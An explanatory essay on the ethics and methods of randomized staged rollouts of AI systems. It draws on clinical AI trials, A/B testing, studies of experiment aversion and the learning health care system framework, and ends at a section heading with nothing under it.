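# When uncertainty about an AI system's effects justifies a randomized staged rollout

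## What a randomized staged rollout is

A randomized staged rollout releases a new system to successive groups of people in random order, so that those who have the system can be compared with those who do not yet have it. The method comes from medical trials, and software companies routinely use a similar one. It is relevant to AI because organisations often deploy AI systems before anyone knows whether those systems help or harm the people they reach. The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system into use whether or not it built it, then has to choose how to release it and what to find out during the rollout.

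### One assistant, forty clinics

Suppose a hospital group with 40 clinics has bought an AI assistant that reads a doctor's notes during the consultation and suggests diagnoses, tests and treatments. The group could switch the assistant on in all 40 clinics on the same day. It could start with ten clinics that its managers pick and add the others over the year. Or it could add clinics at that same pace, but in an order drawn at random. The last two plans use the same software and leave the same number of clinics waiting in any month, but they differ in what the group can learn.

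Suppose the group tracks the share of patients who return within two weeks because the first treatment failed, and the assistant in fact has no effect on it. If the group switches the assistant on everywhere at once, it can compare the results only with its own past. It couldn't tell whether a fall from 10% in spring to 9% in autumn came from the assistant, from newly hired nurses or from a change in how clinics record return visits. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019) list these weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, drawing on their work at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health. They also list regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad figure to move back towards its usual level on its own. Because of this, a hospital that introduces a remedy just after an unusually bad quarter will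 often see an improvement that would have happened anyway.

The managers' plan seems to cure this, since some clinics go without the assistant in the same months. But managers have reasons for their choices. They start where the doctors are keen or where staff have time for training, and such clinics tend to do better in any case. Say the ten chosen clinics have always had a return rate of 8% and the other thirty a rate of 12%. The early-against-late comparison then credits the assistant with cutting returns by a third. The gap that the group observes is a sum:

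observed gap = effect of the assistant in the early clinics + gap that would have existed without it

Here that is −4 points = 0 + (−4), and the group can see only the total in its data. The group could compare each clinic's change instead of its level. That would remove any constant difference between clinics, but keen and well-staffed clinics may also be improving faster than the rest. Conversely, if managers send the assistant to their struggling clinics first, a useful tool can look harmful.

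Drawing lots makes a clinic's place in the queue independent of its prospects. If ten of the 40 clinics are well staffed and the group draws 20 for the first stage, that stage will include five of them on average. A particular draw can still be unbalanced, and about one time in fifteen, eight or more of the ten will end up in the same half. This risk shrinks as the number of clinics grows, and because it is known in advance, a statistician can work out how large a difference luck alone would produce. That calculation isn't possible when a manager chooses the order by judgement. Horwitz's team reduced the risk further by sorting medical practices by size before drawing lots among them.

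A rollout order determined by something unrelated to the clinics' quality can come close to a lottery. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists in trials of AI for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, and they point to rollouts whose timing depends on infrastructure limits or geography. However, someone then has to argue that the geography is unrelated to the outcome, which a lottery makes unnecessary.

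Hospitals have used all these approaches with AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The University of Pennsylvania pilot in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* enrolled 46 clinicians who had expressed interest or been nominated by department leaders. The six health systems in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed volunteers before and after 30 days of use. Stanford staged its release, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, but emergency doctors chose whether to adopt the scribe and then whether to use it at each patient visit. Both choices could skew the comparison, for example if doctors saved the scribe for easy cases or for long ones.

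UW Health in Wisconsin could not practicably give its AI scribe to every clinician at once, so it used a stepped-wedge design, in which all participants eventually get the system and the order is random. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes the design. The trial ran from August 2024 to March 2025. Randomizing the order did not prevent a wide release, as about 800 clinicians now use the tool, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*.

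### Trials, A/B tests and clusters

In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random which participants receive an intervention, then compare their outcomes with those of a control group that keeps the existing arrangement. A pragmatic trial is a randomized trial run under ordinary working conditions, with hurried staff, uneven training and users who ignore the tool, to learn what the intervention does in practice. For example, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly divided 238 physicians in 14 specialties evenly into three groups, two with different AI scribes and one with neither.

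Software companies call this method an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a product among its users. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's handbook on such tests, gives an example of how comparing users without randomization can mislead. Subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users encounter more of them and also have more reason to stay. The chapter also reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, so even people who knew the product well often misjudged what would work.

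Sometimes a trial needs cluster randomization, which randomly assigns groups, such as clinics or all of one clinician's patients, instead of individuals. Horwitz and her colleagues tested a new version of an on-screen alert that prompted nurses to order flu vaccinations, and they randomized by patient because the records software made that easy. Nearly every nurse cared for patients in both groups and so saw both alerts, which ruined the comparison. For their next alert, they randomized whole practices. A large Kenyan trial of an AI assistant, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, also used cluster randomization, grouping patients by clinician. The invented hospital group would need it too, since a doctor who learns something from the assistant while treating one patient will still know it when treating the next. Paskov and her co-authors warn of a problem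 that clusters do not solve: people in the control group of an AI trial can often get access to a similar system on their own, which patients in a drug trial usually cannot.

The method can also be used outside hospitals. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used it on the researchers who review its submitted papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that, among reviewers eligible for either policy, ICML randomly assigned 1,008 to a conservative rule on the use of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and 912 to a permissive one. The analysts then looked at 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, so that they could compare reviews of the same paper.

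### Why benchmark scores do not settle the matter

AI developers usually report benchmark scores, the results of running a model on a fixed set of questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these from trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure the effect on what those people do, how well they do it or how they fare. A system such as the hospital group's assistant can score well on a benchmark without changing any of these outcomes.

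Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared how well language models perform alone with how well people perform when using them. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to consult one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. Consulting a model made no significant difference to people's choice of what to do.

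In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out part of the case. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. Exam questions cannot reveal either failure, because they supply the whole case and test only the model's own answer. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Tests in which a second model played the patient did not predict the human results either.

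The models in that study date from 2024 and much better ones have replaced them, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to systems on sale today. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have. Bean's team expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but leave open whether real users will gain as much. That uncertainty is a reason to repeat the comparison with the current system rather than infer the result from its benchmark scores.

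Professionals lose some of the benefit too. In a review of records from Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the AI's treatment advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those notes may have needed no change, and a review of records cannot show what happened to the patients. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found ten studies of AI tools in everyday use by primary care clinicians. In a randomized trial, one tool, which reads heart tracings, raised new diagnoses of weak heart function from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. Another was excellent at telling melanoma from harmless marks, but every lesion went through the standard work-up anyway, so the study could not isolate any effect on care. Neither of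 the two trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients showed a benefit. The reviewers judged both before-and-after studies to be at serious risk of bias, mainly for the reasons that would mislead the invented hospital group.

### Research and practice

Medicine traditionally separates research from practice, and an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. *The Belmont Report*, written by a US national commission in 1979, is the classic statement of the distinction. It defines practice as work that aims solely at the well-being of a particular patient and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a project that includes any research needs review. A practice does not become research just because it is new.

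Quality improvement, a hospital's organised effort to make its own care better, lies between the two. HHS, the US health department, advises that most such work is not research, so federal research rules require neither committee review nor consent. Its examples include hospitals that adopt a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors and then check their charts to see whether errors fell. A project that introduces an untested clinical intervention and gathers outcomes to learn how well it works may count as research. The assistant in the 40 clinics looks much more like the untested intervention than the proven procedure. In the UK, the Health Research Authority's *Is my project research?* defends leaving routine evaluations of services to health managers, partly because ethics committees could not sensibly review every one.

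Official bodies disagree about whether randomization is enough to make a project research. English guidance for organisations adopting AI and digital tools, the Health Research Authority's *Understanding the difference between research and non-research activities*, allows random allocation of treatment only in research. NIH's *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), written for staff of the US National Institutes of Health, counts as research any planned comparison in which some patients, providers or hospitals get an intervention and others do not, "through a randomization or other process". By that wording, the managers' hand-picked stages would also be research if the group planned to compare them. But NYU Langone's review board agreed with Horwitz and her co-authors, who write, "Randomization alone does not define our projects as research." The board accepted their tests as quality improvement because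 the tests carried minimal risk, served local needs and promoted care that was already recommended. The team sends any question about whether a treatment itself is safe or effective to a clinical trial. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* reports that UCLA's board reached a similar decision about a randomized project with 333 patients.

Hospitals have classified similar trials of AI scribes differently. UCLA registered its trial of two scribes as an operational initiative that was "not being done for research purposes", then published the results in a medical journal. Tundra Space reproduces the registry entry as *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. UW Health treated its own scribe trial as research, sent it through an expedited ethics review and asked the participating clinicians for consent. *Modernizing the Institutional Review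 Board Process for Implementation Science* concludes that the categories remain subjective even where institutions use checklists. Clinicians at the two hospitals ran much the same risks, so a project's label is weak evidence about its ethics.

### Permission, duty and the decision to deploy

Deciding whether to deploy the assistant is separate from deciding how to deploy it. The Kenyan records review found actively harmful AI recommendations in 7.8% of visits, while in 8.0% the tool's advice removed a risk that the clinician's first notes contained. A deployer with figures like these has to decide whether the system is fit for any clinic yet, because randomizing the rollout of a dangerous system only determines who bears the danger. If, on the other hand, good trials had already shown that the assistant helps patients like these, the group would have little justification for withholding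 it from half of them to test it again.

Whether randomizing is permitted depends on whether it leaves anyone in the clinics with worse care than they have a claim to. Judging this usually involves asking whether there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty or disagreement among informed experts about which option is better, and whether patients must consent or an ethics committee may waive that requirement. Being permitted to randomize doesn't oblige the group to do it. For example, the group may randomize the wording of an appointment reminder, but it wrongs nobody if it chooses not to.

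Saying that a group must randomize is a much stronger claim than saying that it may, because it means the group acts wrongly if it deploys on its managers' judgement alone. Horwitz and her colleagues come close to this claim when they say hospital employees have an ethical obligation to evaluate their efforts to improve care and to use the best methods available for making them more effective. *The Belmont Report* also lends it some support, since it says radically new procedures should be formally researched early on and makes medical practice committees responsible for insisting on this. Neither text establishes a general duty to randomize. The best available method is sometimes something else, and a group with two clinics would learn almost nothing by randomizing between them. Establishing a duty requires showing that the knowledge is worth the burden of randomizing and that there is no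 easier way to get it.

A lottery is easier to justify when some people would have to wait anyway. One NYU Langone programme sent community health workers to emergency patients but enrolled only 7% of those eligible. When the hospital began choosing patients at random instead of by convenience, it helped the same number of patients and could now tell whether the help worked. A specialist interviewed by Paskov's team made the same point about companies, which often release products in phases because they cannot serve everyone at once. If some clinics must wait whatever the group does, a lottery takes away little except the managers' freedom to choose the order. But if the group could switch on all 40 clinics on Monday, the lottery creates the wait, and the group owes patients in the later clinics a reason for it.

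## Why deploying without a comparison also needs a defence

If the hospital group switches its assistant on in all 40 clinics on Monday, it should also give its patients a reason, although few people would ask for one. Every patient would then meet a system whose effects nobody has measured, without having been asked to agree. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that people judge launches like this far more gently than they judge experiments. She used the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of finding it more suspect to randomly assign people to one of two options than to give everyone one of those options untested.

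### Meyer's argument

Meyer's simplest example is a letter about retirement savings. An employer adds money to what its staff save, but some save too little to get the full benefit. The chief executive has a hunch that they would save more if the usual letter also told them what colleagues their age put aside. She could send everyone the new letter or keep sending the old one, and hardly anybody would object to either. She could also send each letter to half the staff, which is the only way to find out whether the new one works. *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer's commentary on an article she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, says that managers tend to fear outrage if staff learn of the experiment, and so to send everyone the letter that their intuition favours.

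The reasoning behind the example runs in five steps:

1. The deployer may give everyone option A, and may equally give everyone option B.
2. Nobody knows which option is better for the people who get it.
3. A test gives each person A or B, so nobody in it gets anything that the deployer could not have given them anyway.
4. The test is therefore no worse for them than a decision to give everyone A or a decision to give everyone B.
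5. The test also yields knowledge of which option is better, and a decision to give everyone the same thing does not.

The claim that the test is no worse rests on simple arithmetic. If p is a person's chance of drawing B, then

expected benefit of the test = p × expected benefit of B + (1 − p) × expected benefit of A

and the result always lies between the two expected benefits. When these are equal, the draw costs nobody anything. When the deployer leans towards B, the draw offers people somewhat less than B for everyone would, but still no less than A for everyone, which the deployer was also free to choose. All this concerns people's prospects beforehand. Once the results are in, some of them may well turn out to have had the worse option.

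Managers tend to underestimate how often it is unclear which option is better. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the education company Pearson showed encouraging messages to some students using its software and none to others. Pearson drew public criticism for the test, but the students without encouragement attempted more problems. A company that trusted its instincts might well have given everyone the worse version. Similarly, experienced programmers in a 2025 trial by the AI evaluator METR believed that AI tools were speeding them up when the tools were slowing them down.

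So far the argument shows only that the deployer may run the test. Meyer sometimes argues that organisations should experiment. In her summary of *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, she describes some experiments as "morally obligatory", and in slides for a 2019 talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, she writes that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems, schools and governments, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. The five steps alone don't establish that obligation. Meyer supports it partly on the grounds that tests of digital products are usually quick and cheap, so their makers have less excuse for guessing. She concedes that nobody could justify the cost of a trial for every change that someone in power wants to make.

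### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Meyer developed the argument around a study that Facebook ran with Cornell University and published in 2014. The researchers wanted to know whether emotional contagion, the passing of moods from one person to another, happens through written posts alone. *Web Experiments*, a UC San Diego slide deck for teaching, outlines the design. Facebook altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that each user sees, for people who used the site in English. It ran two experiments in parallel, one showing users fewer positive posts from friends and the other showing fewer negative posts. The study lasted a week and involved about 700,000 users, none of whom knew about it.

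The researchers then counted the emotional words in what these people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the reverse happened when Facebook held back negative posts. The shift was about one word in a thousand, which no individual user could have noticed and only an enormous sample could reveal.

Many users were still outraged, feeling that Facebook had manipulated their emotions for science without asking them. According to *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year*, Facebook's management eventually apologised and introduced expert review of any research that goes beyond routine product testing. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer writes that people became upset once Facebook randomized them to see "essentially the same thing that they were going to see anyway".

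Meyer begins her defence of the study by pointing out that Facebook had already given everyone the News Feed without knowing how it affected their mood. Outside researchers had studied that question for several years and reached contradictory conclusions. Some thought that friends' cheerful posts made users feel worse about their own lives. Others thought that gloomy posts were the problem, that the effect depended on the user's personality, or that the findings were just noise from small samples. Only Facebook could run a trial large enough to settle the matter. Meyer writes that it would have been "a shirking of corporate responsibility and an exploitation of users" for the company to ignore the evidence.

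This argument supports a duty better than the claim that a test is no worse, because it adds signs of possible harm and a company that is uniquely able to check them. It fits the actual study less well, because the researchers measured the words people posted over one week, and someone who writes slightly fewer cheerful words is not necessarily sadder. Their stated question was also about how emotions spread, whereas Meyer's defence covers research into what a product does to its users and excludes experiments on unrelated scientific questions. The Facebook study falls somewhere between these two kinds of research. Meyer also criticised parts of the study, writing with her co-authors in *Nature* that the researchers should have sought ethics review voluntarily and told the users afterwards.

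### Do people dislike experiments, or only bad options?

The A/B illusion is partly a claim about how people think, and Meyer's team tested it in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. The scenarios came from nine domains, including hospital safety, poverty relief and the design of autonomous vehicles. Each participant read about one decision, which was either to give everyone A, to give everyone B, or to run an experiment comparing them. They then rated that decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

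In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of the standard precautions. Participants gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 to hanging them on a poster in the treatment room. They gave 2.74 to an experiment that randomly sent patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Adding that the director would later adopt whichever method had the higher survival rate made almost no difference.

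Another scenario concerned two approved blood-pressure drugs, and the text favoured neither. Participants accepted a doctor who prescribed drug A to all his patients, or drug B to all of them, but again gave lower ratings to a doctor who randomized. The researchers then set the scenario in a walk-in clinic, where patients already got whichever drug the available doctor preferred. The gap in ratings shrank by about 30%, and in a sample from a second survey platform it was much smaller still. A scenario about basic income showed no significant gap.

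The participants' explanations suggest that they judged tests and policies inconsistently. In the four experiments where the team analysed written comments, 18% of those who rated a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a universal policy made that complaint, though the policy imposed the same thing with no more consent. About a quarter of those who rated a test objected to the experimenting itself, for example to treating people like "guinea pigs", compared with one of the 791 people who rated a policy. Nearly a tenth of all participants thought that the experts already knew the answer or ought to. Health workers at Geisinger, a large US health system, reacted much as the public did, though 98% of respondents to an earlier survey there had agreed that good care requires a learning health system, one that continuously studies its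 own routine care.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, had a simpler explanation. Imagine serving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't tolerate dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% of the guests, but choosing between them at random is objectionable to 60%. None of these guests needs to have anything against randomizing. The fair test, on this view, is whether a person rates the experiment below whichever option that same person likes less:

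rating of the test < the lower of the person's ratings of A and B

Each participant in the original studies rated only one decision, so the studies could not show whether the people who objected to an experiment also objected to one of the policies it tested. In the autonomous-vehicle scenario, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment. If nobody would object to both policies, about 30% of people would object to one of them, and that could explain the objections to the experiment without any dislike of experiments.

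The critics estimated the correlation between the two ratings from 99 new participants and used it to re-analyse seven of the nine scenarios. On average the experiment scored 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios were misleading. In one, only the experiment's description revealed that the hospital director had two life-saving reminders and was withholding one from each patient. In the other, only the randomizing doctor seemed unsure how to treat his patients, and he might have been running an illegal trial. The same researchers ran six studies of their own, published as *Critical Condition*, and concluded that people object to unpopular policies rather than to experiments. Participants accepted company experiments, even ones with deception and unequal outcomes, so long as they accepted every policy inside them.

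Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by applying the critics' own criterion. They showed 1,955 people all three decisions side by side and asked them to rate each one and rank the three.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Each person's less-liked policy | A/B test | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
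|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.85 | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drug, walk-in clinic | 3.96 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 4.00 | 4.06 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 4.12 | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.67 | 3.94 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, the test scored below even the less-liked policy, so the critics' arithmetic can't fully explain the results. But people were divided in their rankings rather than united against experiments, and in the walk-in clinic scenario a majority thought the test was the best choice. The critics had also said beforehand that showing everyone all three options would not fix the faults they saw in the hospital and drug scenarios.

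Later work has not settled the dispute. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated a trial comparing two options below the option they liked less, while 6% to 35% rated it above the one they preferred. Both groups disliked experiments with masking rules, but neither showed a significant aversion to a trial of two vaccines. The researchers suggest that people tolerate a trial more readily when they can see that nobody yet knows which option is better. But clinicians disliked a trial of steroids for Covid-19 that the public accepted. Vogt's team also report from separate work that people object less when a scenario specifies consent, though the objections don't go away.

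In 2023, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven medical studies in several Western countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found experiment aversion only in the study that copied the original exactly, and took this as evidence that it does not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the other six studies had changed too many things at once, including the tense of the text and the number of questions, to show which change mattered. They are right, but an effect that such changes can remove is not a fixed feature of public opinion.

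A study with real consequences is better evidence of what people will accept. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. The programme could encourage people with a letter about what they stood to lose, a reminder placed inside the refrigerator, or one of the two at random, as an experiment. Asked which was most morally appropriate, 39% of participants chose the experiment. When another group's votes could decide what happened to 200 actual households, 72% chose it, as did 67% of 75 policy experts and practitioners. These voters could also earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them some personal interest in the knowledge.

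The closest any of these researchers came to asking about AI was asking about autonomous vehicles, with mixed results. Heck's participants rated the test above their less-liked policy. Only 21% of the Germans in the study by Chlond and her co-authors picked the test as the morally best option, but they could pick only one option, and 57% preferred a particular policy. A hospital group that randomizes should therefore expect some complaints, but it should not assume that most patients will object. These results don't show whether the complaints would be justified. People who reject a test while accepting both policies may be confused, or they may have noticed something that the five steps leave out.

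### Where the argument fails

The argument holds only if the deployer is free to give either option to everyone, and sometimes it isn't. Meyer's example is a News Feed designed to swing an election. Facebook should not run such a feed at all, so testing how well it works would be no improvement. As an experiment, the dating site OkCupid told some pairs of users that they were well matched although its algorithm had judged otherwise. Meyer defends that experiment, but Dietvorst and colleagues cite it as a case in which people objected to the policy being tested, since lying to every customer about their matches would also be wrong. The same difficulty arises when people have good reasons of their own to prefer one option. Two breast cancer operations might be equally effective, but a surgeon may not impose either one on every patient, and so has no right to assign them at random.

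The same objection applies to an AI assistant that nobody could responsibly switch on in all 40 clinics. The group might still be right to test it, but for a different reason. Researchers give new drugs to a small number of people first, under close monitoring and nearly always with consent, because a harmful drug could otherwise reach everyone. Meyer thinks some other innovations should be introduced the same way, and in those cases the group can't argue that patients might have got the system anyway.

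Another option is to leave things as they are. Meyer asks critics of a test what they would prefer instead, and she expects them to choose an untested launch. But she accepts that it is sometimes right to stop the practice or to limit how often powerful organisations may impose untested changes. Someone who thinks hospitals shouldn't introduce unproven AI at all can consistently object to both the trial and the launch.

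Even a deployer that is free to launch a change might not have done so without a test. *Introduction and Motivation* describes how staff at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, ignored an idea for longer advertisement headlines for over six months, until a developer tried it on randomly chosen users. It became the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history. Without the test, those users would have kept seeing the old headlines, so the test did expose them to something new. Longer headlines are harmless enough, but a company that uses small tests to try ideas it would never dare to launch outright can't say that its users lose nothing from the tests.

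The five steps also cover only what people receive, not what the test itself requires. Telling staff in advance about the two savings letters would change how they behave, so the employer can't tell them. A hospital group may need to follow patients' records for longer or share them with analysts. A plain launch need not involve these burdens. Concealing a comparison between two truthful letters is much less serious than telling users something false, but it still takes a decision away from them. Meyer recommends having people with no stake in the project review the comparison beforehand and informing participants afterwards, even where the law doesn't require companies to do either. She accepts that review is fallible, since committees both pass bad studies and block good ones. A deployer can also reduce the extra burden by using measurements it already collects.

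The final weakness is that the people being tested may not gain from the knowledge. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of customers without giving them anything more for it. A shop that tests which price display makes people overspend treats its customers no worse during the test than one that picks a display by guesswork, but its customers are worse off once it knows the answer. Meyer excludes such tests from her argument. She defends low-risk experiments in which the people who bear the risk belong to the group that stands to benefit, as when Riot Games tested ways to reduce harassment among players of its online game. Many infamous experiments fail this condition, including the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. An experiment run for revenue can still benefit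 users. A company may also test two honest advertisements, though it has no duty to its customers to find out which one sells more.

### What survives

The remaining argument covers low-risk choices that the deployer could properly make for everyone, where waiting is no better and the results will help the people involved. Many AI deployments may fit this description, including many changes to the layout, timing or wording of a tool that staff already use. In such cases, a deployer can't defend an untested launch by saying that it refuses to experiment on people. It is still changing their care or their work on a guess, and without a comparison it will not find out whether the guess was right.

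The case for requiring a comparison is stronger when there are already signs of trouble. Suppose the assistant is running in ten of the 40 clinics, and doctors in some of them think it leads to needless antibiotic prescriptions while doctors in others think it prevents them. Only the hospital group has the prescribing records from every clinic, and it still has 30 clinics to add. If it could randomize their order at little extra cost, trust in its managers would be a poor reason not to.

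The group would also have to do something with the answer. Meyer holds that a deployer must sometimes publish what it learned, especially if it never asked for consent, so that people can decide for themselves. She does not insist that it change its practice after every test. Suppose the group finds that the assistant does not reduce return visits but does save the doctors time, and keeps it for that reason. That may be a good decision, but the group should tell its patients about both findings.

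## The duty to learn in health care and its critics

Meyer explains when a deployer may compare two options, but she gives only a partial account of when it must do so. The fullest theory of such a duty comes from health care. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) argue that hospitals and their staff have a moral obligation to study the care they provide, and that patients have an obligation to help. The article appeared in *Ethical Oversight of Learning Health Care Systems*, a special report from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The report also included seven commentaries and a companion article by the same six people.

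### The attack on the line between research and practice

The companion article, with Kass as lead author, argues against the distinction that *The Belmont Report* drew between research and practice. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, one of the article's six authors, had been a chief architect of that report, according to The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013).

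Kass and her co-authors argue that the old test for research, the aim of producing generalizable knowledge, no longer separates research from ordinary care. American hospitals must systematically collect data on outcomes to keep their accreditation, and doctors treat most children with cancer under research protocols meant to serve both the child and later patients. Kass and her co-authors also dispute the usual reason for reviewing research more strictly than ordinary care, that it exposes patients to more risk. More than half of medical treatments lack good evidence that they work, and limited data suggest that patients in trials do no worse than patients outside them.

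For example, about 40,000 American women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, though the evidence for the treatment was weak. Only about 1,000 took part in the trial, which found that the treatment had no benefit over standard care and caused much more illness.

The group concludes that the present rules protect patients too little from unproven treatments and too much from harmless studies. Peter Pronovost, another of the six, had led a project that saved thousands of lives by preventing catheter infections in intensive care, but worries about research ethics nearly stopped its expansion. By the group's count, about 30,000 Americans were dying unnecessarily of such infections each year, and few people raised ethical concerns about those deaths.

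All this is good evidence that the word "research" is a poor guide to how dangerous an activity is. But it doesn't show that anyone has a duty to do more research, and the framework is an attempt to justify that duty.

### Seven obligations

The framework covers every "learning activity", which has two defining features. It involves delivering health care or using individuals' health information, and it aims at learning how to improve care or the system that provides it. A randomized trial counts, and so does a hospital's check on its own infection rates. Faden and colleagues then set out seven obligations:

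1. Respect the rights and dignity of patients.
2. Respect the judgement of clinicians.
3. Provide optimal care to each patient.
4. Avoid imposing nonclinical risks and burdens, such as extra visits or leaks of private information.
5. Address unjust inequalities in health care.
6. Conduct continuous learning activities that improve care.
7. Contribute to the common purpose of improving care.

Researchers, clinicians, administrators and the organisations that buy or pay for care share the first six. Patients bear the seventh.

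The framework's users decide whether a study gives patients good enough care by comparing the benefit patients can expect in the study with the benefit they would probably have had without it. Patients in a study of an on-screen prompt to double-check drug doses may be better off, since the prompt may catch errors. Patients in a trial of an entirely new type of drug may do worse than they would on approved treatment. Restrictions on choice matter more when patients care about the choice, so restricting how often a hospital repeats a simple laboratory test matters less, since few patients mind.

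The framework doesn't rank the obligations. In *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles*, Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues (2018) read them as prima facie duties, which bind unless something weightier overrides them. On that reading, the hospital group could have a duty to study its AI assistant and still be right not to, if the study would make patients' care worse. Lecture slides on the framework, *Ethics for a learning health*, add that the more an activity compromises the first four obligations, the more oversight and patient authorization it needs.

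### The institution's duty to learn

Doctors already have a duty to keep their knowledge up to date. Faden and colleagues argue that doctors and their institutions must also add to that knowledge, and they offer three justifications, each of which they consider sufficient. First, patients deserve care based on the strongest evidence, yet American adults were receiving only about half of the treatments that guidelines recommend. Second, a just health system has to provide adequate care that people can afford, now and in future generations, and this requires constantly updated evidence on what works and what it costs. Third, wasted health spending, which they put at up to 30% of the total, threatens the wider economy.

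These are reasons for somebody to learn, and the argument assigns the duty to health institutions because they control patients' care and hold the records, so nobody else can do the work. But this supports the claim that they can do it more than the claim that they should. A hospital is also uniquely placed to study the colour of its corridors, for example, and that doesn't give it a duty to do so. In an earlier article, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *The learning health care system*, Faden, Beauchamp and Kass call learning "morally essential, not morally optional", partly because they assume that no health system can be just without a continuous commitment to improvement. That assumption is plausible for a health system as a whole, but it doesn't follow that any particular study is necessary.

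The duty is more specific for innovations. Faden's group say that hospitals keep adopting new practices, including software that supports clinical decisions, often without systematically assessing the effects. They hold that anyone introducing such an innovation must also commit to learning how it affects patients' health and experience, the value of care and inequalities between groups. The assistant in the 40 clinics fits this description almost exactly, so the hospital group would breach the duty if it switched the assistant on everywhere with no plan to measure any of its effects.

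A commitment to learn does not by itself require randomization. *Learning health care systems* (Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four models of such a system. In one, hospitals only remove the practical obstacles that keep patients and staff out of research, and in another they routinely analyse health records. However, Faden's group require an assessment of whether each learning activity has a sound design. A before-and-after comparison that can't separate the assistant's effect from that of newly hired nurses would do poorly on that assessment. So where a lottery has few drawbacks and no other method would answer the question, the duty to learn amounts to a duty to randomize.

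*Generating Knowledge from Best Care* describes a small version of this choice at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. In 2014, its managers in Colorado wanted to reduce missed appointments and considered simply starting telephone and text-message reminders, but they randomized the reminders instead.

### The patient's duty to contribute

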